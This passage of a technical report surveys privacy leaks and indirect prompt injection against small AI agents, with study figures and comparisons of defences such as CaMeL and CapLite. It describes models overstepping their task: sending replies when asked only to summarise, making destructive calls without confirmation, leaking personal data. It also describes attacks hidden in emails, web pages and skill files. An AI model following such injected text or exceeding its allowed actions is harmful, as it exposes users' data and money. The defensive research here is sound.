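| Qwen3 4B | Human judgements | 41% | 52% | 27% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | None | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Keywords | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Human judgements | 29% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 (remote) | None | 23% | 18% | 63% |

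The keyword reward reduces leaks partly by making the models say less. Human judgements work better, but even the best 4-billion-parameter model gives a clean response only a third of the time.

A prompt asking for privacy made no difference to the untrained Qwen3 4B, which still leaked in 63% of scenarios, but it reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23% to 15%. According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL 30B was good at recognising privacy norms but still leaked images in over 90% of the cases where sharing was wrong.

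More specific instructions helped large models. Goel and Gurevych had three of them name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. When the models didn't refuse, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the messages contained the required information more often. A separate model that filtered finished drafts also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that the share of complete messages fell from 63% to 22.5%. If naming the recipient takes 40 tokens, it adds 2 seconds at 20 tokens per second and 0.2 seconds at 200. A 4-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't benefit as much, judging by Tamber and colleagues' results.

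### What a faster chain changes

Suppose the assistant has to message 12 people about their share of the Lisbon bill, but has the total wrong. The user needs 10 seconds to notice and read the first message. At the slower speeds in the eight-step example, a call takes about 4 seconds, so two or three messages have gone out by then. At the faster speeds, a call takes about half a second, so all 12 people have the wrong figure after 6 seconds.

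People also delegate more when the model is fast. At 200 writes a day, the same 1% error rate produces two wrong writes. Disclosures also add up. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes results for GPT-5 in which privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as use grew from 1 task to 40, and to 25.1% when the same prompt ran five times. Guo and colleagues also found that running each task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

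Retries are therefore riskier for write tools than for searches. Retrying a message may send it twice or reveal something the first attempt left out. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 71 duplicate writes by Falcon3 7B in 200 conversations. Before a retry, the harness should check its own record of whether the earlier call went through.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
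| Least privilege | Gives the model only the tools and records the request needs | Fails if the harness misjudges the request |
| Preview | Shows the exact recipient, file or text | Takes time to read |
| Confirmation | Holds each write until the user agrees | Interrupts the user and stops background work |
| Delayed sending | Leaves time to cancel | Makes every message late |
| Undo | Restores a file or calendar event | Needs storage for old versions and can't recall what someone has read |
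| Write limit | Pauses the chain after, say, three writes | Interrupts legitimate bulk jobs |
| Log | Lets the user find and repair mistakes | Prevents nothing and stores more private data |

Least privilege can prevent mistakes that a better prompt might not. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked Llama 3.3 70B, a server-sized model, only to summarise emails, but it replied to 49.8% of those that contained an ordinary request, such as confirming a meeting. A harness that offered no send tool for summaries would have prevented all of those replies. The harness would need to recognise the type of the user's request, which Qwen3.5 4B did 92% of the time in the home automation test.

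Confirmation also has to come from the harness, because models rarely ask for permission. Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who answered the models' proposals. No model completed more than six of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call with every such call confirmed. Qwen3 8B received 38 yes answers but made the approved call after only 11. Labelling the destructive tools in their descriptions made no measurable difference for any of eight models.

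The simulated user read every proposal, but a real one may not. At a 1% error rate, people see 99 correct drafts for each wrong one, which can get them used to tapping "yes" without looking. If the user reads every draft and catches 90% of the mistakes, a wrong write gets through about every 50 days. If the user reads only one draft in five, a wrong write gets through about every six days, which is hardly better than with no confirmation. A preview that says only "Send message to Ana?" would also hide the oncology appointment, even from a user who reads it.

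Showing fewer confirmation prompts should help people keep reading them. If only 4 of the 20 daily writes delete something or reach another person, the harness can ask the user to confirm those and let the rest through. It isn't obvious where to draw that line. Two people and two language models labelled the BFCL's 49 write functions for Kovalenko and Redchych, and they disagreed on 11. For example, both models counted overwriting a file as destructive, but neither person did.

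When a write goes through without confirmation, undo works best on the user's own data. Moving the budget review back to its old time repairs the calendar, but it also sends six guests a second notice. With the Lisbon bill, a limit of three writes would have stopped the chain after three of the 12 messages, and a 30-second delay would have let the user cancel all of them. Neither undo nor a log can reverse the disclosure once Ana has read about the oncology appointment.

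## Hidden instructions in the data the model reads

An assistant can reveal an oncology appointment by mistake, but someone else can also try to make it do so by putting an instruction in an email, shared file or web page that it will read. This is called prompt injection. If the user asks who still owes money for the Lisbon trip, the harness may put a dozen emails and messages from other people into the prompt, and the model may follow an instruction in any of them as if the user had written it.

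### One context for trusted and untrusted text

A language model receives its standing rules, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of tokens, whereas ordinary programs can keep commands and data apart. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this shared context. The harness can mark where a tool result starts and ends, but the markers are only more tokens, and nothing forces the model to give the text between them less authority.

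The attacker doesn't need access to the phone. The model already has the user's permissions, so the attacker can try to make it open the user's mail.

Running the model locally does not prevent this. It keeps the prompt from a cloud provider, but the model's tools can still send data off the device. A message tool does this by design. Fetching a web page does too, because the request goes to whoever runs the site and the address can contain information. In *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model on local hardware sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs, and restricting which addresses it could contact helped more than changing its prompt.

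Some web pages already contain instructions aimed at AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed about 15,400 such instructions on 11,700 pages, mostly found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. Many were defensive, such as attempts to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors.

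The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained such instructions. Small models followed them in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models. Small models pointed out the instruction in 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for the closed models.

Stripping a page to plain text saves prefill time on a phone, but it also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Small models followed 8% of the hidden instructions in plain text. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text and 1.1% with the page's full code, although the code was so long that a fifth of those runs failed. A structured snapshot of the page as displayed also had a rate of 1.1%, with few failures, so it may be the better choice for a small model.

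### The 2025 study of personal data and newer tests

Much of the research on agents uses AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024 that simulates an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks. Each security test pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text in data that the agent may read. The benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

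Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, used the banking part to test whether attacks could leak data that an agent sees during a task. They combined 16 tasks with four requests for the user's details, three of which asked for a password. Most of the six models leaked something in about 20% of tests, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. The attacks also reduced the share of user tasks completed, by 15 to 50 percentage points for most models.

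Five of the models never complied with a request for the password alone. But when the request was only for details such as the account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed them in 93% of tests. Most of the data on a phone is, like these details, less obviously secret than a password.

The researchers later extended the set to 48 tasks and tested GPT-4o on it. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Two defences had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but no defence did so on the larger set. A perfect score on a small test may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

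These models are now old, and none was small enough for a phone, but newer tests find similar rates. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that use a computer's command line, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in files, settings and program output. On average, 19.6% of attacks influenced what the agent did, and models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs while 26% of the attacks succeeded, so an agent can finish its task even when an attack has worked.

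Tests with fixed attacks can also greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks. An automated attacker that adapted its claims to the assistant's situation succeeded 96.7% of the time.

### Are small models safer or only less capable?

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) provides the most relevant measurements for small models. It tested 15 open models on AgentDojo, 13 of them with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The models ran on server GPUs with reasoning switched off. Without a defence, the models completed 59.4% of tasks when there was no attack, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded.

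Larger models within two families were easier to attack. The last column of the table shows the attack success rate divided by the share of tasks the model completes.

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Attack rate divided by task rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 19.5% | 0.41 |
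| Qwen3 32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 81.4% | 38.4% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 90.7% | 20.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 12.3% | 0.13 |

It would be easy to conclude that small models are safer. But an attack only succeeds if the model also manages to do what the attacker wants:

```
P(attack succeeds) = P(model reads the text) × P(model follows it)
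                     × P(model carries out the attacker's task)
```

In the Qwen3 family, the attack rate rises more than fourfold with model size, but its ratio to the task rate hardly changes. One would expect this if all four models followed the attacker's text about equally often, but the smaller ones more often failed to complete the task it set. The comparison is rough because the attacker's tasks may be easier or harder than the user's.

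Gemma 4 E2B doesn't fit this explanation. It completed more user tasks than Qwen3 4B, yet only 6 of 929 attacks on it succeeded, compared with 115 on Qwen3 4B. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain this gap, so Gemma probably ignores more of the injected text. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model was safer.

Other tests also suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to how often these attacks succeed. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 42.5% against the one with 14 billion, and 27.1% against Llama 3.1 8B. Both Qwen models got at least 90% of ordinary tasks right, and Llama was about as accurate. *Skill-Inject* (2026), which hid instructions in the skill files that users add to agents, found no steady trend with size or general ability.

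Nguyen and colleagues come closest to measuring separately whether an agent follows hidden instructions and whether the attack succeeds. They used a language model to judge whether each attack had influenced the agent, and a script to check for concrete damage. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of ordinary tasks, yet attacks influenced it in 29.9% of runs and did damage in 16.2%. Attacks influenced GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and did damage in 25.8%. The two scores don't measure exactly the same thing, but the small model seems to have been misled slightly more often and to have failed more often at the attacker's task.

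A low attack success rate can also mean that the model never reached the hidden instructions. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 60% of the time when the instructions were in the first tool result and never when they were in the fourth or fifth. Many of those later-position runs ended before the agent got that far. Claude Haiku resisted every attack, but it called no tools in 9 of 20 runs with the instructions in the first result.

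Small models are not reliably safer, and some of their apparent safety comes from incompetence. They did worst in the web summary test, where following a hidden instruction only required writing text. Training a small model to make better tool calls could remove this accidental protection. Retries could also weaken it, because a harness that helps the model recover from a failed call may also help it complete the attacker's call. An attacker can also send more than one message, and at Qwen3 1.7B's rate of 6.8%, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

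### Defences that rely on the model's own rules

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues warned the model not to follow instructions in its data, which cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of attacks that had worked especially well. Separate models that screened the text for danger cut it only to about 44%. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but one success in seven is still too many for an assistant that can send messages.

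Stronger defences let code decide which calls may run. The code needs rules, however, and in four well-known systems the agent's own model writes them for each request:

- In Progent, it writes a policy that lists the permitted calls, and updates the policy as the task proceeds.
- In IPIGuard, it draws up a graph of the calls it will need and how they depend on one another.
- In DRIFT, it writes a planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments.
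- In CaMeL, it writes a program. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from, so that it can block an action that would use untrusted data in a forbidden way.

The developers designed and tested these systems mainly with large remote models. Xu and colleagues ran the systems with each of their 15 models doing all the work. They also tested CapLite, their own system, in which the model writes no rules. The attack column shows the number of successful attacks in 13,935 attempts.

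| Defence | Successful attacks | Models with at least one successful attack | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 15 | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| Progent | 676 | 14 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 13 | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | 214 | 11 | 35.7% | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | 20 | 3 | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% |

Task completion rises slightly under attack for the last two, probably because the attacked tests use some tasks more often than others.

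Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT fail when the model writes rules that are too loose. Suppose the user wants to send Ana a file, and the model writes a policy that allows sending files to anyone. The code will enforce that policy correctly and still let the file go to a stranger. The policies were often too strict as well. Progent's policies blocked between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack, depending on the model. With DRIFT, four models had no successful attacks, but this was also mainly because they did little, completing less than 10% of their tasks.

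CaMeL fails differently because its interpreter applies security rules that the developers wrote in advance. A badly written program usually does no harm, but it may not run. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a runnable program, and on Granite 4.2 8B, 68% did. CaMeL has the model try to repair a broken program up to ten times, so even failed attempts are slow.

A larger model doesn't necessarily write better rules. With Progent, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.2% on the largest. But Gemma 4 12B was better than E2B at writing CaMeL's programs, failing to produce a runnable one in 3.3% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for E2B.

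### CapLite on one request

CapLite takes its rules from the tool schemas and the user's own words. Suppose the user says: "Pay ana@example.com €40 for the Lisbon dinner and put the restaurant's name in the note." CapLite would handle it as follows:

1. Code sorts the tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. `search_mail` is a read tool and `send_payment` is a write tool. Code also marks `to` and `amount` as arguments that decide whom or what the payment affects, and `note` as free text. It blocks any tool it can't classify.
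2. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It commits to one write, `send_payment(to="ana@example.com", amount=40)`, and leaves the note open. From then on, the model can't add, remove or reorder writes.
3. The model makes up to ten read calls. Here it searches the mail and finds a receipt with the restaurant's name.
4. The model writes the note. If a recipient or an amount were still missing, it could only choose from values that code had found in the tool results and that the user had also stated.
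5. Code compares the finished call with the request. The recipient and amount must match exactly, so a request that mentions €400 would not permit a payment of €40. If everything matches, the payment goes through.
6. The model tells the user what happened.

Now suppose the mail search also returns an email with a hidden instruction to pay someone else. The model may treat it as genuine, but the plan contains only one payment, which can go only to the address the user gave. The model also can't fetch an address that appears in the email, because code checks where each read call goes. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

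None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues also devised two attacks against CapLite's own design, and these failed in all 272 attempts. When they removed the final check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded on the eight models they used for this comparison. When they kept the check but let the model add writes after reading, 53 succeeded, because an attacker's goal may use only values that the user happened to mention.

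### What the protection costs

Under attack, agents completed an average of 29.0% of tasks with CapLite, compared with 50.2% without a defence. The drop varied widely between models. Qwen3 1.7B fell only from 14.2% to 13.4%, since it already failed most tasks without the defence. Qwen3.5 4B, one of the most capable small models in the test, fell from 80.9% to 35.1%. A model that is capable enough for a task may therefore no longer be so once the defence is in place.

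The security check causes less than half of the loss. Xu and colleagues analysed 1,046 tasks that failed without any attack. In 43%, the model had planned the wrong writes, usually by planning none. In another 38%, the agent wasn't blocked but still produced the wrong result. Planning before reading is hard for a small model, and some requests don't allow it. "Send everyone who owes me money a reminder" needs one message per person, and the model can't determine how many until it has read the mail.

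CaMeL's programs can loop over records, which helps models that write good code. Under attack, Gemma 4 12B completed 55.5% of tasks with CaMeL and 42.0% with CapLite, and no attack succeeded with either. CaMeL may be the better choice on a laptop that can run a model this size, if the user can accept the wait.

### What CapLite leaves open

CapLite protects the choice of action, recipient, amount and object, but not the text of a message. Hidden instructions could still put a false statement into an email to the right person, or add private details from another source. The risk of leaking private details is greatest when the recipient is the attacker, for example when the user asks the assistant to answer a stranger's email. CapLite also doesn't protect dates and times, so a meeting could end up on the wrong day.

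The assistant's answer to the user is also unprotected. One of AgentDojo's travel goals is only to get a particular sentence into the final answer, and CapLite doesn't prevent it. Xu and colleagues leave this goal out of the attack counts because it involves no tool call. If the user asks which hotel to book in Porto, hidden text in a review could change the recommendation, and the user might then book that hotel themselves.

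The biggest practical problem is requests whose recipient the model has to look up. "Tell Ana I will be late for our next meeting" contains no phone number, so CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm the one it found. The test counted every such question as a failure, and these questions accounted for 8% to 12% of the failures without an attack. The share would probably be higher on a phone, where people rarely dictate their contacts' numbers. Confirmation prompts also lose their value if the user stops reading them.

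Xu and colleagues tried accepting a record if its name matched the user's words, but rejected this method because an attacker could plant a record with the same name. The attack succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts. A contact list that only the user can edit should be a safer source, but the harness would need to verify that no app or email had added the entry.

CapLite also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a phone's built-in functions, but less so for a desktop where the user installs MCP servers and skill files from strangers. In *Skill-Inject*, hidden instructions that looked plausible in context succeeded in 41% to 79% of cases.

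Some legitimate tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in the data it reads, such as "Do what Ana asks in her last email". Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks largely leave out such tasks, so defences that ignore outside text look more useful than they are. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can solve this, because an attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. A rule strict enough to reject every such claim would also reject honest ones.

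### How long the defences take

CapLite used an average of 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the 28,000 of the undefended agent and far fewer than CaMeL's 93,700. Xu and colleagues count prompt and output tokens together, so converting them into time requires an assumption about the split. If 5% are output and the harness keeps no cache, the chain-time formula gives these waits, excluding the tools:

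| Agent | Tokens per task | At 500 prefill and 20 decode tokens/s | At 5,000 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28,000 | 2 min 3 s | 12 s |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 6 min 52 s | 41 s |
| CapLite | 17,100 | 1 min 15 s | 8 s |

If 10% of the tokens were output, CapLite would take about 2 minutes at the slower speeds and CaMeL almost 11. A cache would shorten all of these times, probably most for the undefended agent, because that agent keeps extending a single prompt while the defences give the model several separate jobs. So CapLite may not be faster than an undefended agent on a real phone.

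Its lower success rate also offsets much of the saving. Dividing the time at the slower speeds by the share of tasks completed under attack gives about 4 minutes per completed task for both CapLite and the undefended agent, and 25 minutes for CaMeL. A phone ten times as fast would cut CapLite's figure to 26 seconds. But rerunning a failed task may not help, because a model that planned the wrong writes will often plan them again.
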